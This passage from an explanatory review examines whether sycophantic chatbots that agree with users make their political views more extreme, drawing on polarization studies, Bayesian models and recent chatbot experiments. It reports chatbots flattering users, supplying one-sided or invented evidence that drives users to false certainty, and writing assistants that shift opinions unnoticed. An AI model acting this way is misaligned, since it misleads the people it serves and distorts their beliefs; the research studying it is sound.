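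But these simulations cannot show that people respond to the same rule in the same way. Liu and colleagues caution that their simulations do not establish that agents behave like the people they represent, and here the agents did not reproduce the polarization seen in human groups. The results also depended on wording, as one description of the agents moved the average by −0.44 without any added rule. A simulation might help researchers choose which experiment to run next, but only an experiment with people could show whether a chatbot reply that agrees with someone changes their political views.

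## Can agreement and repetition alone make a view more extreme?

People's views can become more extreme when they state them repeatedly, hear someone agree with them, or sometimes just think about them. None of these requires a new argument or a peer with a stronger opinion, so a chatbot reply that only echoes the user might have an effect that neither classic account predicts. But the evidence comes mostly from face-to-face discussions and nonpolitical judgments.

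### Stating a view and hearing it repeated

In an ordinary discussion, the issues people talk about most are also the ones they hear most about, so Brauer, Judd and Gliner separated speaking from listening. They put 140 students into groups of four who leaned the same way on five political issues, such as national health care or cuts to the military budget. Members met in pairs 15 times. At each meeting, one student spoke for up to 30 seconds on an issue the researchers had chosen while the other listened without replying, and then they swapped roles.

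Each group followed a fixed schedule of who spoke about which issue. For example, one student in each group stated a view on one issue six times without hearing anyone else discuss it, and heard about another issue four times without speaking about it.

Afterwards, the students rated all the issues on a 29-point scale. Each additional time a student had stated a view, the final rating was 0.09 points further from the midpoint. Each additional time they had heard someone else's view, it was 0.05 points further, which was not statistically significant. Hearing from one more person had a larger effect (0.21 points) that just missed significance. As Brauer and colleagues note, either classic account could explain why the number of people mattered more than the number of statements. This result suggests that replies from five accounts would push Dana's view further toward the extreme than five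 replies from one account.

The effect of speaking varied a lot between groups, so the researchers transcribed discussions from 16 of them. Speaking had a stronger effect in groups whose members reused one another's arguments (a correlation of 0.62). The quality of the arguments did not explain this. The number of times members simply stated their position made no difference. This suggests that repeating Dana's point about rent might matter more than telling her she is right, but 16 groups are too few to be confident about that.

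A second experiment tested the effect of repetition directly. Groups of three discussed six issues for 16 minutes, changing topic every two minutes when a bell rang. Each member had a secret role. Two had to keep bringing up particular issues. In half the groups, the third had to reuse the others' arguments and add few new ones, using phrases such as "I agree with Andy that we should". In the other groups, the researchers told all three not to repeat one another's arguments, and the third could not even say "Good point!"

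The member who reused the others' arguments behaved much like an echoing chatbot. In groups with an echoing member, people's ratings were 0.44 points more extreme for each time they stated a view, compared with 0.14 points in the other groups. This difference was only marginally significant until the researchers excluded one group that said almost nothing about any issue.

Echoing strengthened the link between speaking about an issue and becoming more extreme on it. The persuasive-arguments account would predict the opposite, because the members who avoided echoing were supposed to supply new arguments. However, groups with an echoing member did not become reliably more extreme overall, and new arguments in the other groups may have made up the difference. The assigned roles influenced how often people spoke about each issue but didn't fully determine it, so some people may have spoken more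 because their views were already hardening.

If the result carries over to a forum, an echo should have little effect on Dana if she posts once and leaves, but more if she keeps restating her case. At the rates in the second experiment, five more statements would be associated with a shift of 2.2 points if someone echoed her and 0.7 points if nobody did, on a scale that runs 14 points in each direction from the midpoint.

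Brauer and colleagues suggest three reasons why an echo might have this effect. Hearing an argument from someone else could make it easier to remember, or the speaker could feel responsible for an argument that others have adopted. They favour the third, validation, in which people conclude that an argument must be good if someone else uses it. They regard this as an extension of the persuasive-arguments account, since people would be persuaded by their own arguments. In the earlier sum, Dana's rent argument would gain weight although she had learned no new reason.

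### Thinking without talking

Repeating a view may make it more extreme partly by making people think about it. The psychologist Abraham Tesser found that thought alone can make attitudes more extreme. Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, asked 64 students how much they liked fictitious people described by four or eight adjectives. The students rated each person again after spending 90 seconds either thinking about that person or answering unrelated questions.

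Ratings became more extreme in 52% of cases after thinking and in 39% after the distraction. Almost all of this difference came from people described by four adjectives, and thinking made almost no difference when there were eight. Tesser and Cowan attribute this to people adding ideas that fit their first impression, which is easier when they know little about the person. Tesser's earlier work had found a similar effect on political and social issues, where a shift was more likely the longer people spent thinking.

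An echo might therefore move someone with a vague impression of the minimum wage more than it moves Dana, who has already worked out her reasons. But it can have this effect only if it makes the person think about the issue. If "you're absolutely right" settles the matter for Dana, she may think about it less than she would have after no reply.

The explanation resembles the idea that people persuade themselves with arguments they think of themselves, but Tesser and Cowan could not confirm the explanation. When they asked students to list their thoughts, those who had spent time thinking did not list more thoughts that fitted their first impression. The researchers blamed the measure, because students had unlimited time to write and could think of new things while writing.

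### Agreement and confidence

Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019) lists corroboration as a third cause of group polarization, alongside information and social comparison. On this account, people who are unsure of a view often state it mildly. When someone agrees with them, they become more confident and have less reason to hold back.

The most direct evidence comes from four studies in *Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity* (Baron et al., 1996). In the first, college women gave more extreme ratings of attraction after someone agreed with them and less extreme ratings after someone disagreed. In the second, dental patients rated the comfort of the dentist's chair, and agreement made their ratings more extreme whether it came from other patients or from the dentist. In the third, people gave more to charity and were more confident in their opinions after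 someone agreed with them.

Social comparison does not easily explain the dental chair result. Few people would compete to rate a dental chair the most comfortable, and a dentist is not a patient's peer. The persuasive-arguments account does not easily explain it either, because patients seem unlikely to have heard a new argument.

In the fourth study, Baron and colleagues tested the role of confidence by varying how long people saw what they were rating. As the researchers expected, agreement and disagreement affected confidence more after a short look than after a long one. But the effect on extremity was the same in both cases, which is some evidence against the idea that confidence causes the shift. A statistical analysis of the same data supported the idea, since confidence accounted for the link between agreement and extremity. Because the researchers only measured confidence, this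 is weaker evidence than an experiment that controlled it directly.

These studies are the best reason to think that agreement can make people more extreme even when they hear no arguments. They conflict with Mäs and Flache's small experiment, where people who saw only opinions did not become more extreme. The topics might explain the difference. A patient has probably never thought about how comfortable the chair is, whereas Dana has a settled view on wages that one stranger's agreement may not change.

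### Approval as a reward

Agreement may also strengthen a view simply because it is pleasant. Banisch and Olbrich built a computer model on this idea, with no arguments in it at all. Each simulated person can express one of two opinions and keeps a running score of how well each has gone down with others. After someone responds to an opinion, its score changes as follows:

new score = 0.95 × old score + 0.05 × response

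The response is +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. People usually express the opinion with the higher score, but one time in ten they try the other. Their conviction is the gap between the two scores.

Suppose Dana's score is 0.3 for supporting the wage rise and 0 for opposing it. One agreeing reply raises her score for supporting it to 0.335. If everyone around her supports the rise, her conviction eventually approaches the maximum of 2, even if they all support it only weakly. A group that leans one way can therefore become highly convinced just by approving of what its members say.

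Unlike these peers, a sycophantic chatbot would also approve if Dana tried out the opposite view. The table shows what the rules imply if she supports the rise in nine posts out of ten. Banisch and Olbrich did not simulate this case.

| Who responds to Dana | Her conviction at the start | After 50 posts | After 500 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers who all support the rise | 0.30 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| A chatbot that agrees with whatever she posts | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.08 |

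At first the chatbot makes Dana more convinced, because she mostly posts in favour of the rise. Over time she learns that opposing it earns just as much approval, and her conviction almost disappears. If she never posts against the rise, she doesn't learn this, and the chatbot's approval keeps her conviction high. Most people on a political forum probably argue against their own view less than one time in ten.

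The model shows that approval could polarize people if they respond to it in this way, but it doesn't establish that they do. It also includes only two opinions, so it can't measure how extreme an opinion is. Conviction in the model is closer to attitude certainty, so someone could reach maximum conviction and still want the same modest wage rise.

### Agreement as evidence

Agreement can also be a reason to be more confident, even without an argument. If a friend who knows about wages agrees with Dana, that is some evidence that she is right. The evidence is weaker the more likely the friend would have been to agree even if she were wrong.

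Suppose Dana is 70% sure that an $18 minimum wage would leave low-paid workers better off. This is a question of fact, so she can be right or wrong about it. A peer agrees with her 80% of the time when she is right and 40% of the time when she is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives her confidence after the peer agrees:

(0.70 × 0.80) / (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.40) = 0.56 / 0.68 ≈ 82%

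Now suppose a chatbot agrees 95% of the time whether she is right or wrong:

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 70%

How much a reply that agrees with Dana should change her confidence depends on the ratio between how often its source agrees when she is right and how often it agrees when she is wrong. The peer is twice as likely to agree when she is right, so each such reply doubles the odds that she is right. The chatbot agrees more often than the peer does, but it is equally likely to agree whether she is right or wrong, so its agreement should not change her mind at all.

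If Dana mistakes three chatbot replies for three independent peers, she doubles the odds in her favour three times, from 7:3 to 56:3, a probability of about 95%.

| What Dana reads | What she takes it for | Her confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One agreeing reply from a peer | A peer | 82% |
| One agreeing reply from a chatbot | A chatbot that agrees either way | 70% |
| Three agreeing replies from a chatbot | A chatbot that agrees either way | 70% |
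| Three agreeing replies from a chatbot | Three independent peers | 95% |

In the last row, Dana reasons correctly from a false belief about who is replying. People can make a similar mistake with human replies, for example by treating the opinions of three friends who read the same article as independent.

A chatbot's disagreement can be informative even if the chatbot is only slightly more likely to agree with a user when she is right. If she starts out 70% confident, and the chatbot agrees 95% of the time when she is right and 90% of the time when she is wrong, its agreement raises her confidence only to 71%. One disagreement lowers it to 54%, because the chatbot is twice as likely to disagree when she is wrong.

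So far, only Dana's certainty has changed. Whether her view also becomes more extreme depends on how she forms it. Suppose she would rate the policy +3 if she were sure it helped workers and −3 if she were sure it harmed them, and she averages the two ratings, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. If she is 70% sure the policy helps, she rates it +1.2. At 82% she rates it about +1.9, and at 95% she rates it +2.7. But if she thinks the policy would help only a little, she could be 95% sure of that and still rate it +1.

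### Chatbots that choose the evidence

Two recent papers apply the same kind of reasoning to longer conversations and find that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a perfectly rational user. In both papers, though, the chatbot supplies new evidence along with its agreement.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, imagine a user who tells a chatbot their current theory and gets an example back. A sycophantic chatbot gives examples that would be typical if the user's theory were true, whereas an unbiased one would draw them from the real world. The user does not know the examples are biased and treats each one as new evidence, so they become more confident in the theory without getting closer to the truth.

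Their calculation also shows that users' average belief does not change. Suppose 100 people are each 70% sure of the same theory, and sycophantic chatbots eventually make them all certain. About 70 will be certain that the theory is true and about 30 that it is false, so the average is still 70%. This happens because people in the model who are 70% sure of a theory put forward the rival theory 30% of the time. Someone who always posts the view they favour would usually become more sure of it.

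Batista and Griffiths then tested 557 people on a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they gave a guess, rated how likely it was to be right and received another sequence from a chatbot. If someone guessed "numbers that go up by 2", a chatbot instructed to confirm the guess might offer 8, 10, 12, while one instructed to challenge it might offer 2, 8, 14.

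| Chatbot's instructions | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Give random sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Challenge the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With no special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses, but it raised confidence only a little. Most of the gap between the conditions arose because the random and challenging sequences made people doubt guesses that were usually wrong. The agreeable chatbots did harm mainly by keeping people from seeing evidence against their guesses.

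The participants also had no political stake in the answer, and every chatbot gave them new sequences, including one in another condition that was told to praise people's thinking. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of an echoing reply, such as "Great guess!" followed by 2, 4, 6 again.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated conversations about a claim that is either true or false. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. An impartial reply gives one of two true facts, chosen at random. A sycophantic reply gives the evidence, true or invented, that best supports the opinion the user has just stated. The user assumes every reply is impartial.

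Each fact points to the truth 60% of the time, so a fact that supports the user's view multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A user who starts at even odds needs 12 more supporting facts than opposing ones to reach 99% confidence. Chandra and colleagues counted how often users became that confident in the false answer within 100 rounds.

This rarely happened when the chatbot was always impartial. It was significantly more common when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it happened in half of the conversations when all replies were. Users all started undecided but split into two groups, one nearly certain of the truth and the other nearly certain of the opposite.

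The researchers also tried two remedies:

- **Only true facts.** When the chatbot could choose which facts to mention but could not invent any, false certainty became less common. It still rose with the share of sycophantic replies.
- **Suspicious users.** Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and estimated how often from its replies, did much better. They were still misled more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above that, the flattery became easier to spot and the risk fell.

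Using both remedies left a smaller risk. However, a chatbot that told only selected truths misled suspicious users more than one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selective truths leave fewer signs of bias.

For political views, these models closely resemble the persuasive-arguments account. The chatbot acts like an argument pool that always leans towards whatever the user last said. If it replied without evidence, users in either model would become more confident only if they treated the agreement itself as evidence, as Dana does when she mistakes a chatbot for three peers. Experiments that separate validation from facts can test whether real users do this.

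### Putting one's name to a chatbot's words

When Marcus posts a chatbot's reply to Dana as his own, he publicly makes a statement that may be stronger than his actual view, and he might come to believe it.

People readily accept such statements. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 people in the UK to write paragraphs about political proposals (*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, 2026). A chatbot then wrote a version from each writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. Writers edited the chatbot's version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time. Just over half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better.

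Other participants, who did not know a chatbot was involved, thought the writers of the chatbot versions held more extreme views (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and were more confident (by 7.8 points). Most writers said they would not want a chatbot to make them seem more extreme. Yet when the researchers warned a new set of writers that this could happen, those writers did not edit the text more often. Telling the chatbot to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the effect either.

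Röttger and colleagues measured how writers came across, not what they believed afterwards. The chatbot paragraphs also seemed far more informative, by 23.4 points, so many probably contained reasons the writers had not given. If the writers did change their minds, those new reasons could be the cause.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) report two experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with 2,582 people who wrote about social issues while a chatbot suggested how to finish their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and a survey afterwards found that participants' attitudes had moved towards it. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale.

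One explanation is that people persuade themselves by writing an opinion down. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had a stronger effect than reading ready-made arguments, which fits this explanation. But according to Particle.news, attitudes shifted even among people who did not accept the suggestions, so reading the suggestions while writing must have been enough to influence them.

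In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this might happen by interviewing 19 people who had written about social media on a mock Reddit page with an opinionated chatbot, and by analysing 1,291 writing sessions. The chatbot offered suggestions whenever writers paused for about two seconds, often before they had worked out what to say. Writers then judged the suggestion and built on it instead of searching for their own ideas. Topics from the suggestions appeared in the finished texts even when the researchers accounted for words that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control.

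On this evidence, co-writing changes people's minds at least partly by giving them ideas, as the persuasive-arguments account predicts. Earlier experiments also found that most people did not notice the influence. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" (AIhub, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, 2023).

Marcus's case differs from these experiments in two ways. He pastes in a finished reply, so he may think about it less than someone who writes a paragraph sentence by sentence. The experimental chatbots also favored the same side whatever the writer believed, while a sycophantic chatbot agrees with the user's post. Researchers could test whether signing a stronger statement is enough to change his view by giving people a draft that expresses their own reasons more forcefully. Some would post it under their names,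 others would only read it, and all would state their views privately before and after.

If posting the draft does change people's views, the direction of the change will depend on whose posts they answer. Marcus would become more extreme by echoing people on his own side. But if he used a chatbot to answer his opponents and it agreed with them too, he would be endorsing their views under his own name, and the same process could make him more moderate.

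## Which part of a sycophantic answer moves political attitudes?

Experiments that ask people for their own views suggest that one-sided facts move political attitudes, while praise and agreement mainly make the conversation more enjoyable. Most of this evidence comes from three experiments on four political issues. A larger experiment, mainly on economic decisions, seems to conflict with this, because a chatbot that favoured each person's side made their choices less extreme. The persuasive-arguments account can explain both findings, but only if people already know most of what an agreeable chatbot tells them in support of their view.

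### Separating facts from validation

Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 people in the United States had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the four groups:

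- The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to validate and affirm the participant's view on gun control.
- The disagreeable chatbot had instructions to question that view and open the participant up to other perspectives.
- The ordinary chatbot discussed gun control without special instructions.
- In the control group, the chatbot talked about owning cats and dogs.

Everyone rated their support for gun control, and their certainty about it, before and after the conversation. The control group shows how much these ratings change when people just chat with a chatbot and answer the same questions twice. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 1,019 people, a newer model (GPT-5) and three other issues: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

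Iyer reports that the sycophantic chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and attitude certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These changes are small. If the points are percentages of the scale's full width, a rise of 2.68 would move Dana's rating of the $18 minimum wage from +2 to about +2.16.

The researchers had expected the ordinary chatbot to make people more extreme too, but it produced no significant increase. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann's paper on their own larger experiment, describes the study as finding that standard models had no effect and that explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable ones "sometimes" shifted attitudes. Rathje and colleagues say more definitely that the disagreeable chatbots lowered both extremity and certainty. It is safer to say that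 the ordinary chatbot had no detectable effect on extremity, since a small increase could have gone undetected. The ordinary chatbot is probably the better comparison for the Reddit study, because few people who pasted in ChatGPT's replies would have told it to flatter anyone.

A chatbot told to validate someone's view on gun control will usually do two things. It will say that the person is right, and it will bring up facts that support them. The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini), separated the two by telling some chatbots to provide facts and others to agree or disagree without any. Replies to Dana in the four new conditions might look like this:

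| | With facts | Without facts |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | "You're right. Staff also tend to stay longer when pay goes up." | "You're right, and you've clearly thought hard about this." |
| Disagreeable | "I'm not so sure. Some shops cut staff hours when wages rise." | "I'm not so sure. Have you tried seeing it from the other side?" |

People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Enjoyment, by contrast, depended on validation rather than facts. Rathje and colleagues concluded that one-sided facts caused the effects on both extremity and certainty.

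This is the most direct evidence so far on what an echoing reply might do, and it favours the persuasive-arguments account. But three features of the experiment limit how much it can show.

The key comparison was between agreement and disagreement, not between agreement and the control conversation about pets. If bare disagreement annoys people and hardens their views as much as bare agreement does, the two groups will look alike even though both have moved. Comparing each group with the control group would show whether this happened.

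The experiment was also fairly small for detecting an effect of a few percentage points, with 1,183 people spread over five conditions, or about 240 in each. It could easily have missed an effect of validation half as large as the effect of facts.

A reply without facts can still contain an argument. "Anyone who works full time should be able to pay the rent" states no fact, but it is a reason to support the wage rise. The sycophantic chatbot without facts may therefore have done more than echo people's views. This makes the result slightly stronger evidence about echoes, because even a chatbot that was free to give reasons did no better than one that disagreed.

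### Certainty, enjoyment and feeling above average

Certainty rose more than extremity, as we would expect if people treat selected facts as a fair sample. Participants seem to have done so, since they saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The unsuspecting users in the models by Batista and Griffiths and by Chandra and colleagues make the same mistake.

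Sycophantic chatbots also strengthened people's belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This finding gives the social-comparison account little support. In the one-upmanship version of that account, a chatbot that makes Dana feel further ahead of her peers gives her less reason to shift her position. However, the experiment measured personal traits, and feeling unusually clever is different from believing that you support the minimum wage more strongly than your friends do.

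Validation could still affect political views indirectly. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to talk to them over the disagreeable ones. If Dana returns to a chatbot because it is pleasant, and it gives her a few more facts for her side each time, validation has led her to hear more of those facts, even though it hasn't changed her view directly. None of the three experiments followed people long enough to test this.

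### A chatbot that agreed and still moderated people

Conlon and Schwardmann asked whether agreeable advice pushes people further in the direction they already lean. In March 2026, they recruited 1,510 people in the United States, each of whom completed ten of 30 decision tasks. In one task, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The researchers doubled the amount sent, but there was a 10% chance that the money would be lost.

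Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending little or a substantial amount. Before making the final decision, they either had no chat, talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talked to a more sycophantic one. The two chatbots had the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one was also told to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Half of the chats used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2.

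The study measures polarization as a gap:

polarization = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

Suppose people who lean towards generosity send $2.00 on average and people who lean the other way send $0.50, a gap of $1.50. If the averages become $1.85 and $0.65 after a chat, both groups have moved against their initial leaning and the gap has fallen to $1.20.

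The ordinary chatbot had an effect of about this relative size. The table gives the results in standard deviations, averaged over all the tasks.

| Condition | Shift among people leaning up | Shift among people leaning down | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | −0.11 | +0.10 | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | −0.01 | +0.02 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic one had no significant effect compared with no chat (95% interval about −0.10 to +0.04), so it could have increased polarization only very slightly. Regression to the mean, which may explain the Reddit result, does not bias this comparison, because people in the no-chat condition also stated a leaning first and would have drifted back just as much.

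The ordinary chatbot was still sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations that could affect the decisions, such as the boredom of a counting job or its high hourly wage, and used another language model to record which ones came up in each chat. On average, 62.0% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77.3% for the more sycophantic chatbot. Both tended to agree with participants and flatter them.

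After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people made less extreme choices but were more certain that their choice was the best one for them, by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 on the others. The more sycophantic chatbot increased this certainty further, but it did not make choices more extreme than they were without a chat. A user who says a chatbot has convinced her may therefore have become more certain of a more moderate view.

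Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In Rathje and colleagues' political experiments, people preferred a chatbot that validated them, but the alternative was one that challenged them. Here, even the ordinary chatbot was friendly and agreeable. People may like being agreed with only up to a point that ordinary chatbots have already reached.

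### What experts expected, and how typical the chatbot was

Most experts did not predict the depolarization. Conlon and Schwardmann described the tasks to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Most of them (84.7%) correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would make people's choices more polarized. Only six expected both that this chatbot would depolarize choices and that sycophancy itself would increase polarization.

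The result might have been due to an unusually restrained chatbot, so the study also compared that chatbot with 54 other models from eight companies. Each received the same 60 opening messages, one for each leaning on each task. Every model gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones. About 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version with extra instructions. Models released since 2024 showed no significant trend towards more sycophancy. This comparison covers only first replies, and a model could become more agreeable as a conversation goes on.

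It is much less clear that the result applies to politics. Only one of the 30 tasks asked for an opinion on a public policy, a hypothetical measure that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. A few others touched on public questions, such as the value of a carbon offset or how to share a prize fairly. Most of the 30 concerned topics such as savings, lotteries, coffee and tax calculations. Even the voting task was a game in which people could pay $0.30 for a chance to help pass a measure that would earn them $2.

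The depolarizing effect was similar in moral and non-moral tasks, and in tasks with and without a correct answer. But no party has a position on an invented inflation policy, and people don't risk their friends' disapproval by changing their minds about it. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or self-image is at stake, and Cheng et al. (2026) found that it made people more certain they were right in personal conflicts.

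### Flattery on a less familiar issue

Another experiment varied information and flattery separately on an actual political question. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested attitudes towards ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing just one. A chatbot gave participants information biased either for or against ranked-choice voting, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone.

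The bias of the information had a strong effect on attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller, separate effect. This second effect is some of the best evidence that validation influences attitudes. Rathje and colleagues also found that information had the larger influence, but their third experiment detected no effect of validation without facts.

The difference may arise because fewer people have firm opinions about ranked-choice voting than about abortion or gun control. People who already knew about the system were less affected by both the bias and the flattery. The persuasive-arguments account predicts that they would resist the biased information, since less of it would be new to them. It doesn't predict that they would also resist flattery, unless flattery works by making people more willing to accept new information. A simpler explanation is that people with settled views are harder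 to persuade by any means.

People who tended to assume that machines are objective were more influenced by biased content, as one might expect, but people who trusted AI more in general were less influenced by it.

The experiment does not show what happens when a chatbot agrees with someone, because the researchers assigned the chatbot's position at random. It could flatter a supporter of ranked-choice voting while arguing against that system. Flattery also always came with biased information, so the effect of flattery alone remains unknown.

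### Reinforcing chatbots and chatbots with a party

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, looked at what people do after a chatbot has agreed with them. They asked 83 students whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. Each student discussed the question with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that reinforced their view, opposed it or gave arguments on both sides. The students then discussed it in a text chat with a research assistant, who disagreed at first and gradually worked towards a consensus.

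After the chatbot conversation, 59% of students in the opposing group had changed their stated position, compared with 33% in the reinforcing group and 31% in the balanced group. The difference between the opposing and balanced groups was statistically significant, but the difference between the opposing and reinforcing groups fell just short. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

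These figures are a poor measure of how extreme the students' views became, because the researchers sorted answers only into support, opposition and no clear position. A student who went from mild to passionate support would count as unchanged. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell how many students would have changed their answer anyway. And the reinforcing chatbot followed "I completely agree with you" with another argument in every round, so it did more than echo the student's view.

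In the later discussion with a research assistant who opposed their views, students whose chatbot had agreed with them expressed agreement in 49% of their exchanges, compared with 39% in the balanced group and 31% in the opposing group. This was unexpected, because they had just heard several arguments for their own side. They may have picked up the chatbot's manner. Wang and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why Reddit comments became less hostile.

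In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to write about an issue that mattered to them. GPT-4.1 then played a supporter of their own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with what they had written. The conversation lasted up to four exchanges.

Participants' positions ended up equally extreme in all four conditions. They enjoyed the conversation most when the chatbot belonged to their party and agreed with them, so this study also found that agreement affected enjoyment but not extremity. Every group had a political chat, so a shift common to all four conditions would not show up.

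The conversations did change where participants thought each party's supporters stood. Participants placed their own party's supporters 5.4 points further from themselves on a 100-point scale when a chatbot from that party disagreed with them than when it agreed. An agreeing chatbot from the other party made that party's supporters seem 11.3 points closer. Participants changed their estimate of their own side but kept their own position. This is some evidence against the mistaken-norm version of social comparison, which predicts that Dana will state a milder view once she learns that her own side is less keen on the wage rise than she thought.

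That may partly reflect how the study measured opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a summary of their own statement, which they had just checked and approved. Many would have started near the top of the scale, with little room to become more extreme. They could have become milder, but might have felt foolish disagreeing with something they had written a few minutes earlier.

### Could new arguments explain both main results?

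The persuasive-arguments account could reconcile the political experiments with the one on decisions. In its formula, only newly accepted arguments change a person's attitude. A chatbot can therefore spend most of a conversation supporting someone's view and still weaken it, if the person already knew the supporting points but hadn't thought of the opposing ones.

Conlon and Schwardmann propose much the same explanation. Someone who leans one way is more likely to have overlooked considerations on the other side, so these carry more weight when the chatbot mentions them. Chatbots do tell people things they didn't know about politics. In British trials with 2,858 people, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot taught people about as much as searching the internet.

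The explanation also has to fit the study's proportions. With 201 considerations across 30 tasks, each task had six or seven, or about three on each side. Suppose a participant has already thought of two of the three that support her leaning and none of the three that oppose it. One in three of the chatbot's supporting points would then be new to her, as would all of its opposing points. If every new point has the same weight, each 100 points the chatbot raises would have the following effect.

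| Type of chatbot | Supporting points | New supporting points | New opposing points | Net push towards her leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 62.0 | 20.7 | 38.0 | −17.3 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | +3.1 |
| One that gives only supporting points | 100 | 33.3 | 0 | +33.3 |
| One that only repeats her own points | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows match the experiment quite well. The ordinary chatbot clearly depolarized people, while the more sycophantic one had almost no effect. The third row resembles the sycophantic chatbot that gave one-sided facts about politics and made people more extreme. The last row is the echoing reply.

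But the match depends on what people knew at the start. If the participant had also thought of one of the three opposing points, the ordinary chatbot's net push would be about −5 and the more sycophantic one's about +11. The second chatbot should then have polarized people more than the first depolarized them, but that didn't happen. The explanation works only if people are much more familiar with their own side's points than with the other side's. In the example that fits, an opposing point is three times as likely to be new as a supporting one.

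This is plausible for a short list of considerations about an unfamiliar task, but less so for gun control, where most people have heard the other side's main arguments many times. Even opposing points would tell them little new. That could explain why the ordinary chatbot moderated people's choices about lotteries and savings but had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

The decision study also gives some evidence that content mattered more than tone. Across tasks, the share of supporting considerations predicted the effect on polarization better than agreement did, and flattery predicted it worst. Each extra percentage point of supporting considerations went with about 0.011 standard deviations less depolarization. On that trend, the effect would reach zero when about 80% of the considerations were supportive, and a chatbot that raised only supporting considerations would increase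 polarization by about 0.2 standard deviations. That last estimate extrapolates well beyond the average of either chatbot, so it is only a rough guide. The tasks also differed in many ways besides how supportive the chatbot was.

### Other explanations for the depolarization

People may have discounted the chatbot's support, since agreement from a source that usually agrees is weak evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann also mention this possibility, which predicts the same results as the argument-based explanation. Opposing points count for more under the argument-based explanation because they are new, and under this one because they come from a source that usually agrees.

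The explanations predict different results when a sycophantic chatbot raises an objection that the user already knows. Dana has long worried that small shops could not afford the wage rise. If only new arguments matter, the chatbot's mention of this worry should not change her rating. If she discounts the chatbot's agreement, the same remark should make her doubt herself, because a chatbot inclined to agree with her still raised the problem. Researchers already have a list of considerations for each task, so they could test this by asking participants before the chat which ones they have already thought of.

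Social comparison may also have contributed. After the ordinary chat, the two groups' guesses about what other participants had chosen moved closer together by 0.11 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann take this as a sign that people treated the chatbot as a source of information about others' choices. Participants may have moderated their decisions partly because the other option now seemed more common, or they may have changed their minds first and assumed that others would think the same.

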